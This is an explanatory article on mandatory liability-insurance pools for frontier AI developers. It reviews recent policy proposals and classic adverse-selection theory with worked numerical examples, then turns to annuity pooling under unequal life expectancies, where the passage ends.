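# Adverse selection and cross-subsidy in a mandatory insurance pool for AI developers

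## What is a mandatory insurance pool for AI developers, and who has proposed one?

Under a mandatory insurance pool for AI developers, the law would require the companies that build the most capable AI models to carry liability insurance, and their combined payments would cover the losses that any one of them causes. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are usually called frontier developers. No country appears to run such a pool yet, but since 2024 a few legal scholars and people in the insurance business have proposed versions of one, often by analogy with the nuclear industry.

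Developers differ in what they build and how much care they take, so they would bring unequal risks to the pool. If they all pay the same price, the safer ones subsidize the riskier ones. Economists have studied this transfer for decades, mainly in health insurance and retirement annuities. Whether their results apply to a handful of AI companies depends a lot on how the pool is structured and sets its prices.

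### How liability insurance works

Liability insurance pays people whom the policyholder has injured, whereas fire insurance pays for the policyholder's own loss. The policyholder pays a premium, usually once a year. When a claim succeeds, the policyholder pays the first part of the damages, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit. The policyholder also pays anything above the limit.

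Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 million of damage for which it would be liable. Its expected loss is 1 percent of $500 million, or $5 million a year. It buys a policy with a $20 million deductible and a $300 million limit. If the accident happens, the developer pays the first $20 million, the insurer pays the next $300 million, and the developer owes the remaining $180 million. The insurer's expected payment is 1 percent of $300 million, or $3 million a year. A premium equal to that expected payment is called actuarially fair. Real insurers charge more to cover their costs and make a profit, and more still when the 1 percent is a guess.

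Buyers often know more about their own risk than the insurer does. If everyone is charged the same price, cover is a bargain for risky buyers and a poor deal for safe ones, so the risky buy more of it. This is called adverse selection. As safe customers reduce their cover or leave, the average claim rises and the insurer has to raise the price. The standard remedy is a mandate, a legal duty to carry a stated amount of cover, which keeps safe customers in the pool, but at a single price they subsidize the risky ones. For example, if one developer's fair premium is $2 million, another's is $4 million and both pay $3 million, the safer developer overpays by $1 million a year. That excess is its implicit loading, and the transfer from the safer developer to the riskier one is the cross-subsidy.

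Moral hazard is a separate problem that starts after someone buys insurance. Once someone else bears part of the loss, policyholders have less reason to take care, and some will be less careful. Deductibles exist partly to counter this.

A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Suppose the developer above owns only $100 million. Without insurance, it can lose at most $100 million, so the accident's expected cost is $1 million a year to the developer and $5 million a year to the world. The policy would not help the developer, because it would still owe $200 million after the insurer paid $300 million and would go bankrupt either way. A purely self-interested firm in that position will not buy the cover at any price, which is the most common argument for making it compulsory. Frontier developers are much richer than this, but some of the accidents people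 worry about would also do much more damage.

### Four kinds of pool

Every insurer pools risk in a loose sense, because it pays one customer's claim out of other customers' premiums. Catastrophic AI losses call for a bigger pool, since few insurers would risk enough of their own capital to cover a single developer.

One kind of pool is a group of commercial insurers, each taking a fixed percentage of every policy and paying the same percentage of every claim. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US reactor operators, is one such group, as Reddy explains in an essay on AI liability. Like a single insurer, a group can charge each customer a different premium, but the customer can't get a competing quote.

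A joint underwriting association is a pool that the state requires insurers to join. Several US states set these up in the 1970s, when doctors could not find malpractice cover. The association sells to applicants whom the ordinary market has turned away, and its member insurers share any deficit. Its prices can differ by class of risk, usually with a regulator's approval. But because the association is meant to keep cover affordable for these applicants, there is steady pressure to hold the price for the worst risks below their expected cost. The insurers pay the shortfall and pass it on to customers who have nothing to do with the risk. None of the AI proposals described below takes this form, though it would be an obvious fallback if a law required cover that no insurer would sell.

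A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, who share its surpluses and sometimes its deficits. Members can agree to charge one another different premiums, but this is awkward because those who would pay more also have votes.

Under retrospective assessment, members pay no upfront premium, but each pays a share of any loss after it happens. A law or contract fixes the formula for these shares in advance, and members pay different amounts only if the formula provides for it. An equal split is in effect a uniform premium paid late. A split by revenue or computing power charges larger members more but ignores how careful each member is. The method also relies on members still being able to pay when the bill arrives.

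These forms can be combined. US reactor operators, for example, both buy cover from the syndicate and owe assessments for losses above that cover. All four forms leave at least some room to charge members different prices, so the legal form only partly determines what each member pays. A lot also depends on whether the people who set the prices can tell riskier members from safer ones, and whether they have any reason to charge them differently.

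### The proposals

Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, wrote two short workshop papers that are among the earliest proposals. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, modelled the scheme on the US nuclear industry. Frontier developers would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be strict (victims need not prove carelessness), exclusive (nobody else would be liable) and capped, and they would have to insure it. Trout doubted that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thought it would just make them build less.

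Trout argues for the mandate partly because compulsory cover, he claims, eliminates adverse selection and so keeps premiums down. This seems right about the decision whether to insure at all, but a developer could still choose how much cover to buy above the minimum. Premiums would also come down only on average, because a pool can overcharge its safest members if they cannot leave. Trout also cites a version of the winner's curse, in which the developers that get ahead are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risks. If so, a successful developer may regard even a fair premium as a subsidy to its rivals, and complaints about cross-subsidy will be poor evidence that one exists.

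Trout expected insurers to combine their capital and to set premiums by modelling how accidents could happen, because there would be too few past claims to rely on. Regulating premiums, or using a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, would guard against monopoly pricing. The paper leaves open how much premiums would differ between developers.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes mandatory government insurance for losses too large for any private insurer. Developers above a certain level of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. Risk estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would use a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, honest answers earn the most, provided respondents expect most others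 to be honest too.

Trout wanted these fees to reflect risk, and criticised the nuclear programme's indemnity fees because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output and so rewarded no other precaution. The AI scheme has nearly the same fault, because Trout recommends basing the fee on "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Two developers with the same effective compute would pay the same fee even if their safety practices were very different. Trout mentions individual fees only in a passage on how to stop developers from lying in the survey. The revenue would go to safety research and other public programmes, with no reserve for victims, so the scheme is closer to a tax than to a pool. Trout also compares it to a tax.

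In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes three layers of cover that combine private and public money. Developers would carry mandatory private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would back reinsurance (insurance for insurers) against the extreme cases. Recurring losses leave a claims record, which would let the pool begin to charge members based on their past claims.

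Trout (2025) returned to the subject in December 2025 in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and favours a narrow mandate that covers a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies typically exclude. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would serve them all. The law would bar pure captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their own parent company.

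Trout's main idea is that insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers do more to strengthen their customers' care than moral hazard does to weaken it. Higher policy limits can make moral hazard worse. Insurers can strengthen care by monitoring customers, attaching conditions to cover, paying for safety research and pricing each customer's premium individually. For Trout, risk-rated premiums are therefore one tool among several, and a pool could in principle push its members toward safety through inspections and conditions while charging them all much the same. Trout also reports the sceptics' evidence that competing insurers underprice risk to win market share, an incentive that a sole insurer with compulsory customers would not have.

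Several US measures rely on government-licensed private organisations to check developers' safety, and developers would typically choose and pay their own checkers. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) expects this to produce the leniency that discredited the credit-rating agencies after 2008. He would give the job to liability insurers instead, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk.

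Weil discusses pricing in more practical detail than Trout. Insurers would base premiums on training compute, capability and safety evaluations, and the scope of deployment, all of which they can observe before any loss. They would charge more when the evidence was ambiguous, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to assess. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment.

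If this worked as described, there would be little cross-subsidy, since an insurer that overcharged a safe developer would lose it to a competitor. There might also be little pooling, because a handful of developers spread over several insurers would leave each insurer with one or two customers. But Weil accepts that the premium reflects risk accurately only for losses the insurer could pay. Like the developer, the insurer could not pay for larger losses, so extreme risks are unlikely to affect the price. For these losses Weil suggests, among other tools, making every frontier developer liable for a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes, but does not say how to divide the shares. A careful developer could then avoid subsidizing other developers' ordinary losses but still have to subsidize their catastrophic ones.

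In the most recent proposal, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) return to the idea of a mutual. They argue that a mutual insurer with the frontier companies' own money at stake would enforce standards, put incidents through peer review and pool safety research. It could do this with either uniform or risk-rated premiums. In the earlier *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist cited as an example the Philadelphia Contributionship, the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, which gave people a reason to build in brick. Mutuals might also form without a mandate. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggested that developers might set up their own if the law made them share liability for one another's disasters.

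The three advocates of the mutual all work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup, so they have a commercial interest in this market growing. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) discloses this job and says that the research for the piece predates it and was not funded by the company.

### Insurance and law in late 2026

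The insurers that a mandate would rely on are currently backing away from AI risk. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state insurance commissioners have approved over 80 percent of carriers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Most of these exclusions concern businesses that use AI, and existing policies generally still cover AI-related damage. The filings are better evidence of insurers' fears than of what coverage a frontier developer can buy.

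OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance coverage. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported coverage, and that Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of it. According to CSIS, specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

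CSIS mostly blames missing information. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safety controls customers describe exist, so they cannot price adverse selection or moral hazard. They therefore have little basis for charging safe customers less. Even with better information, a single faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once, and pooling works best when members' losses occur separately.

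Weil is more hopeful, and notes that insurers covered satellites, reactors and cyberattacks before they had much loss data. But CSIS observes that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed the verification methods that would have let insurers control risk as well as price it.

In its filing for a share offering, dated October 26, 2026, Anthropic goes further than the think tank. The company warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe, EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. It also says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Companies write such passages to protect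 themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they lean toward the worst case, but the coverage limits now on sale also suggest that insurers could not cover a catastrophe. A mandate set at that scale would need capital from outside today's insurance market, and CSIS, like Stetler, looks to a federal backstop.

The claims a pool would have to pay depend on liability law, which US legislators are still debating. Weil describes four measures. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have shielded developers from tort suits if they met a private body's standards. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which certification helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it, and Virginia has ordered a study. Weil mentions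 no duty to insure in any of the four, and says that adding one to the FRONTIER Act would require an amendment. The rules for drivers, contractors and nuclear operators provide precedents for such a duty.

A shield like the Californian one would also remove many of the claims that make one developer more expensive to insure than another. Premiums would fall and the cross-subsidy would probably shrink, but people injured by a model would bear the losses those claims would have covered.

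## What does insurance theory predict when members of unequal risk share one price?

Most insurance theory describes markets where customers can refuse to insure and insurers compete for the rest. Economists explained in the 1970s why a uniform premium in such markets tends to drive out the customers who cost the least to insure. These models do not directly describe a compulsory pool, because a mandate removes the option to refuse. But a mandate may leave in place some of the other freedoms that cause this problem.

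### How one price drives out good risks

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) begins with used cars, whose sellers know their quality and whose buyers do not. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer. Both sides could gain from the sale of every car. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price falls to 0.75, owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average remaining car is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, buyers would get at most three-quarters of what they paid, so nobody trades.

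Insurance customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. When low-risk customers leave because the shared price is too high for them, the price rises for those who remain and more of them leave, a spiral economists call unravelling. Akerlof used it to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. He cited a 1956 survey in which 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital cover, compared with only 31 percent of those over 65.

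In the same survey, insured men over 65 had average medical expenses of $70 and uninsured men $80, the reverse of what adverse selection predicts. Akerlof took this as a sign that insurers were wary of older people, and they may have been turning away the sick. The theoretical case for compulsory cover doesn't depend on the survey. Even if everyone were willing to pay the expected cost of their own cover, insurers might still be unable to afford to sell it.

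Unravelling can also stop partway. In one example, each buyer has wealth of 100 and might lose 64. The chance of this loss is 20 percent for low-risk buyers and 50 percent for high-risk buyers. Each buyer's utility is the square root of wealth, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it, which makes buyers risk-averse.

An uninsured low-risk buyer has an expected utility of 0.8 × √100 + 0.2 × √36 = 9.2, the same as from a certain wealth of 9.2² = 84.64. This buyer would therefore pay up to 100 − 84.64 = 15.36 for full cover, which is 2.56 more than the expected loss of 12.8. That 2.56 is the risk premium, the most a buyer will pay above the expected loss to avoid the risk. By the same calculation, high-risk buyers have an expected loss of 32 and would pay up to 36.

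Suppose insurers sell only full cover, at one price that just pays the claims. If 10 percent of buyers are high-risk, the price is 14.72, and the low-risk buyers overpay by 1.92 but stay. Once the high-risk share passes about 13 percent, the price exceeds 15.36, the most that low-risk buyers will pay. They leave, and the price rises to 32 for the high-risk buyers who remain. A voluntary member will stay in such a pool only if the amount it overpays, its implicit loading, is no larger than its risk premium.

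### Why competition breaks a shared contract

Real insurers also choose how much cover to sell. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models insurers that compete on both price and quantity. In the model, insurers know how many buyers are high-risk but not which ones, any insurer can enter the market, and each customer buys only one policy. The market is in equilibrium when no policy on sale loses money and any new policy would lose money. The equilibrium is called pooling if high-risk and low-risk buyers choose the same policy, and separating if they choose different ones.

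Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that a pooling equilibrium cannot exist in this market. High-risk buyers are more likely to claim, so they value each extra unit of cover more. An insurer can therefore attract the low-risk buyers by offering less cover at a lower price.

Suppose 5 percent of buyers are high-risk and everyone has full cover for a premium of 13.76, which leaves each with a certain wealth of 86.24. A rival offers a policy with a deductible of 10 for a premium of 11.5. Low-risk buyers value this policy as much as a certain wealth of 86.5, so they switch, while high-risk buyers value it only as much as 83.4, so they stay. The rival expects to pay out 10.8 per customer and earn 0.7. The original insurer is left with only the high-risk buyers, who each pay 13.76 and cost it 32 on average.

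So if an equilibrium exists, it has to be a separating one. High-risk buyers get full cover at their fair price of 32, which leaves them with 68. Low-risk buyers would like full cover at their own fair price of 12.8, but then the high-risk buyers would buy it too. Insurers have to shrink the low-risk policy until the high-risk buyers no longer want it. If the policy pays C after a loss and costs 0.2C, a high-risk buyer is indifferent when

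0.5 × √(100 − 0.2C) + 0.5 × √(36 + 0.8C) = √68.

Solving for coverage gives a C of about 9.2, so low-risk buyers can insure only 14 percent of the possible loss, for a premium of 1.84. This leaves them as well off as if they had 85.43 for certain. If insurers could recognise them as low-risk, they would have 87.2. The presence of high-risk buyers therefore makes them 1.77 worse off, even though they pay no cross-subsidy and the high-risk buyers gain nothing.

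The separate policies may not last either. A full-cover pool leaves everyone with 87.2 minus 19.2 times the high-risk share. If that share is below about 9 percent, the pool gives low-risk buyers more than 85.43 and high-risk buyers far more than 68, so both types would abandon the separate policies for it. Pools with less than full cover can attract both types up to a share of about 13 percent. But a rival can then draw the low-risk buyers out of any pool by offering a policy with a deductible, so no set of policies is stable. This happens when high-risk buyers are few, or when the two types are so similar that the subsidy per buyer is small. Rothschild and Stiglitz add that if risk varies continuously from buyer to buyer, an equilibrium never exists, because some buyers with nearly equal risk would always gain by pooling.

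Both failures are called unravelling. In Akerlof's kind, there are no gains from trade, given what insurers cannot see. In the other kind, there are gains, but competition among insurers never reaches a stable way of sharing them. Hendren's *Unraveling versus Unraveling* (2014) showed that the two cannot occur together in a model with one possible loss.

The result holds even if customers don't know their own risk exactly, as long as their estimates are right on average. Rothschild and Stiglitz also consider customers who all believe that they are average. A pool of such customers still fails if the safer ones are also less risk-averse, because they are the first to accept less cover for a lower price. An AI developer that has no idea how dangerous its models are could therefore still help cause a voluntary pool to fail.

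A more serious limit for AI is that the model covers only risks an insurer can diversify. The paper lists nuclear war, floods and plagues as risks that do not average out across customers. An AI catastrophe is probably another, and the price of insuring one would depend heavily on the insurer's capital as well as on each developer's expected loss.

### When pooling or cross-subsidy survives

Many insurance markets survive despite adverse selection, so a theory in which they often have no equilibrium looked incomplete. One solution is to change how insurers expect their rivals to respond. *A Model of Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Wilson, working paper 1976, published 1977) assumes that an insurer will not launch a policy that would lose money after rivals withdraw the policies it makes unprofitable.

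The deductible policy above fails this test. Once the original pool closed, its high-risk customers would take the rival's policy too, because 83.4 is much better than 68. The rival would then expect to pay out 11.61 per customer while collecting a premium of 11.5. An insurer who foresees this loss will not offer the policy.

The surviving pool is the one low-risk buyers like best, which usually offers less than full cover. With 5 percent high-risk buyers, everyone would buy about 49 of cover for a premium of 10.55. Low-risk buyers overpay by 0.74 but prefer this to the separate policies. Once the high-risk share exceeds about 13 percent, low-risk buyers prefer the separate policies, and Wilson's equilibrium is the same as the one Rothschild and Stiglitz found.

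Insurers can also subsidise one policy with another. *The Rat Race and Internal Labor Markets* (Miyazaki, 1977) models the same kind of subsidy in wages, where a firm pays its most productive workers less than they produce and its least productive workers more. *Product differentiation and performance in insurance markets* (Spence, 1978) extends the idea to insurance with any number of risk classes.

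In the example with 5 percent high-risk buyers, low-risk buyers pay 10.29 for cover of 47.9, which is 0.71 more than the fair price. There are 19 of them for each high-risk buyer, so their overpayments cut the high-risk premium for full cover from 32 to 18.53. The lower premium makes high-risk buyers less tempted by the low-risk policy, so the insurer can raise that policy's cover from 9.2 to 47.9 without attracting them. For low-risk buyers, this extra cover is worth the subsidy while the high-risk share is below about 18 percent. Above that, the subsidy would cost them more than the extra cover is worth, so they don't pay it.

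Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko (2018) model a market in which insurers and customers choose what to disclose about the customers' policies. In their model an equilibrium always exists. Everyone buys the pooled policy that is best for low-risk buyers, and high-risk buyers add undisclosed cover, at the fair price for their own risk, until they are fully insured.

The table shows the results of each arrangement in the example when 5 percent of buyers are high-risk. "Equivalent wealth" is the guaranteed wealth that a buyer would find as good as the arrangement.

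| Arrangement | Low-risk cover | Low-risk premium | Low-risk equivalent wealth | High-risk cover | High-risk premium | High-risk equivalent wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0 | 0 | 84.64 | 0 | 0 | 64.00 |
| Separate policies | 9.2 | 1.84 | 85.43 | 64 | 32.00 | 68.00 |
| Full-cover pool | 64 | 13.76 | 86.24 | 64 | 13.76 | 86.24 |
| Pool best for low-risk buyers | 49.1 | 10.55 | 86.35 | 49.1 | 10.55 | 81.82 |
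| Subsidised pair of policies | 47.9 | 10.29 | 86.36 | 64 | 18.53 | 81.47 |
| Pool with private top-up | 49.1 | 10.55 | 86.35 | 64 | 18.01 | 81.99 |

Low-risk buyers do about equally well under any of the last four arrangements, and better under all four than under the separate policies. Subsidising dangerous customers costs little when they are rare. This changes quickly as their share grows, and in a pool of only five or six developers, a single reckless one makes up 17 to 20 percent.

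Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how insurers react to one another, and there is little evidence on that. Rothschild and Stiglitz called Wilson's assumption a "peculiar halfway house" because under it insurers respond to a new rival by dropping policies but never by adding them. They also saw no reason why one small insurer among many would anticipate these responses, and thought such foresight more plausible in a market with few sellers. Insurance for frontier AI would probably have few sellers.

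Mimra and Wambach (2011), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for the Wilson Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, modelled the foresight explicitly by letting insurers withdraw their offers after seeing their rivals'. Their model always has an equilibrium in which customers get the subsidised pair of policies. But insurers can also sustain policies that earn them a joint profit, so customers might get worse terms in exchange for stability.

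Scarce capital, however, can make pooling less likely. *Adverse Selection in Insurance Contracting* (Dionne, Fombaron and Doherty, 2012) describes a model by Inderst and Wambach in which no insurer has enough capacity to serve the whole market. An insurer offering a pooled policy then cannot be sure of getting a fair mix of customers, so pooling is less of a threat to separate policies. Each buyer can end up with a policy priced for their own risk, with no cross-subsidy. AI insurers would be both few and short of capital, so theory alone does not settle whether a voluntary market would pool. Hendren (2015) told students that economists had no agreed model of competitive insurance markets "despite 50 years of research".

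Insurance theory treats a single insurer, such as the one Trout proposes for AI, as a separate case. According to Dionne and colleagues, a monopolist that can recognise each customer's risk sells everyone full cover at the highest price they would pay, which in the example is 15.36 for low-risk customers and 36 for high-risk customers. If it cannot tell them apart, it offers high-risk customers full cover on slightly better terms. Low-risk customers get partial cover, priced so that they are no better off than without it, or no cover at all if there are too many high-risk customers. A profit-seeking monopolist would therefore rather sell the two groups different contracts than charge everyone the same price. Customers' right to refuse cover limits what the monopolist can charge. A mandate removes that right, which is why Trout suggests regulated premiums or a mutual.

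### What a mandate changes

A mandated pool lasts because the law stops its members from leaving, which makes it different from a pooling equilibrium, where members stay because nobody can profitably offer them anything better. The proof that competition destroys pooling is therefore no reason to expect a mandated pool to collapse. Nor would the pool's survival show that its safest members gain from it.

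Suppose 30 percent of buyers are high-risk and the law requires everyone to buy full cover at one price. The premium is 18.56, which leaves each buyer with 81.44. The other 70 percent, who are low-risk, would have the equivalent of 85.43 with the separate policies or 84.64 with no insurance, so they would leave the pool if they could. High-risk buyers gain, because they would have only 68 with the separate policies. Compared with those policies, the mandate raises equivalent wealth by about 1.24 on average.

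Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, developed a more general way to weigh such gains and losses. As in Akerlof's setting, insurers sell one standard policy and compete only on its price. Customers are ordered from most to least willing to pay. For each customer, the demand curve shows the most they would pay, the marginal cost curve shows their expected claims, and the average cost curve shows the average expected claims of that customer and everyone before them. Under adverse selection, the customers willing to pay the most also have the highest expected claims, so marginal cost falls as willingness to pay falls and stays below average cost.

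It is efficient to insure anyone who would pay more than their own expected claims. But insurers have to cover their average cost, so they sell insurance only up to the point where the demand curve meets the average cost curve. Customers beyond that point go uninsured, even if they would pay more than their own expected claims.

One of the paper's examples has three groups:

| Share of customers | Expected claims | Most they would pay |
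|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 30 |
| 60% | 5 | 20 |
| 30% | 4 | 7.5 |

The average claim is 6.2, and at that single price everyone buys, so adverse selection does no harm beyond the transfer from low-risk to high-risk customers. Now suppose insurers can charge men and women differently, and that the middle-risk customers are all women and the rest are all men. Women pay 5. The average man costs 8, which is more than the low-risk men will pay, so they leave and the price for the remaining men rises to 20. Premiums now reflect risk a little better, but 30 percent of the customers are uninsured. Premiums based on computing power could likewise drive safe developers out of a voluntary AI pool if they grouped a very safe developer with a very dangerous one.

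A mandate would bring the price back to 8. The men who are cheapest to insure would then pay 8 for cover that is worth 7.5 to them and costs 4 to provide. Each would be 0.5 worse off than without insurance, but society would gain 3.5 from insuring him, which is the cover's value minus its cost. The 4 he pays above that cost is a transfer to the men who are more expensive to insure. A subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 per policy, funded from outside the pool, could also have kept the cheapest men in without a mandate.

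This conclusion changes once insurers have to pay to sell policies and check claims. Einav and Finkelstein cite studies that found substantial charges above expected claims in markets from car insurance to annuities. If running costs add 4 per policy in the example, covering one of the men who are cheapest to insure costs 8 but is worth only 7.5 to him, so each policy the mandate forces on these men wastes 0.5. In general, a mandate covers some people whom the market wrongly left out and others who value cover at less than it costs, so whether it does more good than harm depends on the market.

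These models value cover by what the buyer would pay, which makes sense when the buyer bears the loss. Much of the benefit of AI developers' liability insurance goes to victims, so the calculation should include that benefit too. A judgment-proof developer's low willingness to pay is therefore poor evidence that the mandate requires too much cover, although the cost of running the insurance still counts against the mandate.

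Much also depends on choices the mandate doesn't set, such as how much cover developers buy above the minimum. *Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* (2022) finds that the same curves and lessons apply almost unchanged when customers can buy from several insurers at a constant price per unit. If the law lets insurers compete for developers, insurers can also use deductibles and exclusions to attract the safe ones. The curves leave this out because they treat the policy's terms as fixed. Einav and Finkelstein say this omission may explain why most studies have found only modest welfare losses from selection.

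### When cautious people buy more cover

All these models assume that the customers keenest to insure are the riskiest, but sometimes they are the safest. Cautious people may both buy more insurance and take more care than reckless people. This is called advantageous selection, and it reverses several of the usual conclusions.

*Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets* (de Meza and Webb, 2001) models a market in which cautious customers keep premiums low, and the low premiums attract reckless customers who would otherwise go uninsured. Because each policy has administrative costs, the market ends up with too much insurance. A tax on insurance can then make everyone better off by leading the reckless customers to stop buying it.

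In a simple example, an insurer faces equal numbers of cautious and reckless customers and spends 2 per policy on administration. A cautious customer has expected claims of 4 and would pay up to 12 for cover. A reckless customer has expected claims of 10 and would pay up to 10.5. At a uniform premium of 9, both buy and the insurer breaks even, although the reckless customer's policy costs 12 to provide and is worth only 10.5 to that customer.

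With a tax of 5 per policy, the reckless customers drop out and the cautious ones pay 11, which covers 4 in claims, 2 in costs and the tax. The government shares the revenue equally among everyone, so each person gets 2.5. After this refund, the cautious customers pay 8.5, down from 9 before the tax. The reckless ones give up a policy worth 1.5 more to them than its price and get 2.5 in return.

Researchers have found advantageous selection in some insurance markets. Einav and Finkelstein report that people who buy long-term care insurance tend to take more precautions and are less likely to enter a nursing home. Private policies that supplement Medicare also show advantageous selection, which seems to arise because people with higher cognitive ability tend to buy more cover and spend less on health care. Studies of other markets have found adverse selection or no clear pattern.

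The usual test for adverse selection compares the claims of people who bought more cover with those of people who bought less. Higher claims among the first group could reflect adverse selection or moral hazard. To separate the two, researchers need prices that vary for reasons unrelated to customers' risk. They can then check whether average claims change as a lower price brings in more customers for the same policy. A handful of AI developers with few or no large claims would give them almost no data.

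The developers who worry most about accidents may plausibly also spend the most on safety and be the most eager to insure. A voluntary pool might then attract the safest developers first, and a mandate would raise their premiums by bringing in riskier ones. If the reckless customers in the last example would pay no more than 5 for cover, they would stay out of a voluntary pool, and the cautious customers would pay 6. Under a mandate with a uniform premium, both groups would pay 9.

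## What happens when retirees with unequal life expectancies share a pool?

Most public pensions are compulsory pools with a uniform price. Two people of the same age who have earned the same pension get the same income for life, even if one is healthy and the other is seriously ill. Economists can use death records to compare how long different groups live and estimate who gains from this arrangement and who pays for it.

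A life annuity turns a lump sum into an income that lasts until the buyer dies. It insures against outliving one's savings, so healthy buyers cost the insurer more because they may collect for 30 years. Retirees expected to die early are the low-risk members of an annuity pool. The money left when members die early helps pay those who live longest.

### Two retirees, one price

*Swimming with Wealthy Sharks* (Milevsky 2018) begins with two 65-year-olds, Simon and Heather, who have each paid $350,000 into a pension scheme and will receive $25,000 a year. Simon is ill and expects to live 10 more years, while Heather expects to live 30. At 3 percent interest, 10 years of payments would cost $212,750 today and 30 years would cost $487,250. The total is $700,000, which equals what the two paid in.

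The scheme balances, but Simon has paid $137,250 more than his own annuity is worth, and Heather has paid $137,250 less than hers is worth. Simon's excess is an implicit loading equal to 64.5 percent of his fair price, even though the price includes no charge for costs or profit.

In this example the loading is a pure loss to Simon, because Milevsky assumes at first that both retirees die exactly when expected. A man who knows he has 10 years left doesn't need longevity insurance, since he could put $212,750 in the bank and draw the same income. Real retirees don't know when they will die, so they may gain from a pool even if it charges them more than they can expect to get back.

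### Why short lives are harder to plan for

Without an annuity, a retiree has to hold money back in case they live to 95 or 100. Most die sooner and leave some of it unspent. Milevsky argues that this problem is worse for people in poor health, because their remaining lifespans vary more in proportion to their average length. Simon expects to live another 10 years but might live 30. Heather would have to reach 155 to live three times as long as she expects.

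Milevsky measures this with a model that Benjamin Gompertz proposed in 1825, in which an adult's death rate grows exponentially with age. If the rate at 65 is h and it grows at rate g, then t years later it is

h × e^(gt),

and the chance of surviving those t years is

exp[(h/g) × (1 − e^(gt))].

For Americans near the median income, g is about 9 percent a year, so the death rate doubles roughly every eight years.

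Milevsky fitted the model to US death rates by income for 2001 to 2014, which the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues had collected. For men in the lowest 1 percent of incomes, the estimated death rate at 65 is 3.02 percent a year and rises by 6.56 percent with each year of age. For the highest-income men, it is 0.42 percent and rises by 8.74 percent. The poorest men's death rate is seven times that of the richest at 65, but less than five times at 85. Biologists call this convergence the compensation law of mortality, and Milevsky notes that it remains controversial. The data by income stop at age 63, so the figures for retirees are extrapolations.

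The coefficient of variation of longevity is the standard deviation of a person's remaining years divided by their average. At 65 it is 61 percent for the poorest men and 39 percent for the richest. It would be 100 percent if the death rate never rose with age. These estimates imply that about one in 15 of the poorest men lives at least twice as long after 65 as the average for his group, compared with about one in 10,000 of the richest.

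Milevsky says that the lifespans of people with high mortality also vary more in absolute terms, but the paper's estimates for men imply the opposite. The standard deviation of lifespan is about 9 years for the poorest men and 12 for the richest. The argument therefore depends on relative variation, which is arguably the right measure for someone deciding how long a fixed sum must last.

### When pooling stops paying

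Milevsky values this protection using annuity equivalent wealth, the amount of ordinary savings that would leave a retiree as well off as $1 converted into an annuity. If that amount is $1.25, converting savings into an annuity is worth as much to the retiree as a 25 percent increase in wealth. The amount depends on the retiree's risk aversion, γ, which is higher for people who care more about keeping their spending steady. The square-root utility in the earlier insurance example corresponds to a γ of 0.5, and Milevsky's main results use a γ of 3.

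A retiree with an annuity can spend the same amount every year. Without one, the best plan is to spend less with age, keeping spending proportional to the chance of still being alive raised to the power 1/γ. In the Gompertz model, this is the same as planning with a death rate of h/γ, so a retiree with a γ of 3 has to make their savings last as if their death rate were a third of its actual value.

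Let a(h) be the fair price of $1 a year for life for someone with death rate h. If annuities are fairly priced, then

annuity equivalent wealth = [a(h/γ) / a(h)]^(γ/(γ − 1)).

If the retiree has to pay a pool price P instead, this is multiplied by a(h)/P. The low-risk member gains as long as the result is above 1, which means that the implicit loading, as a percentage of the fair price, is smaller than the percentage gain that a fairly priced annuity would have given.

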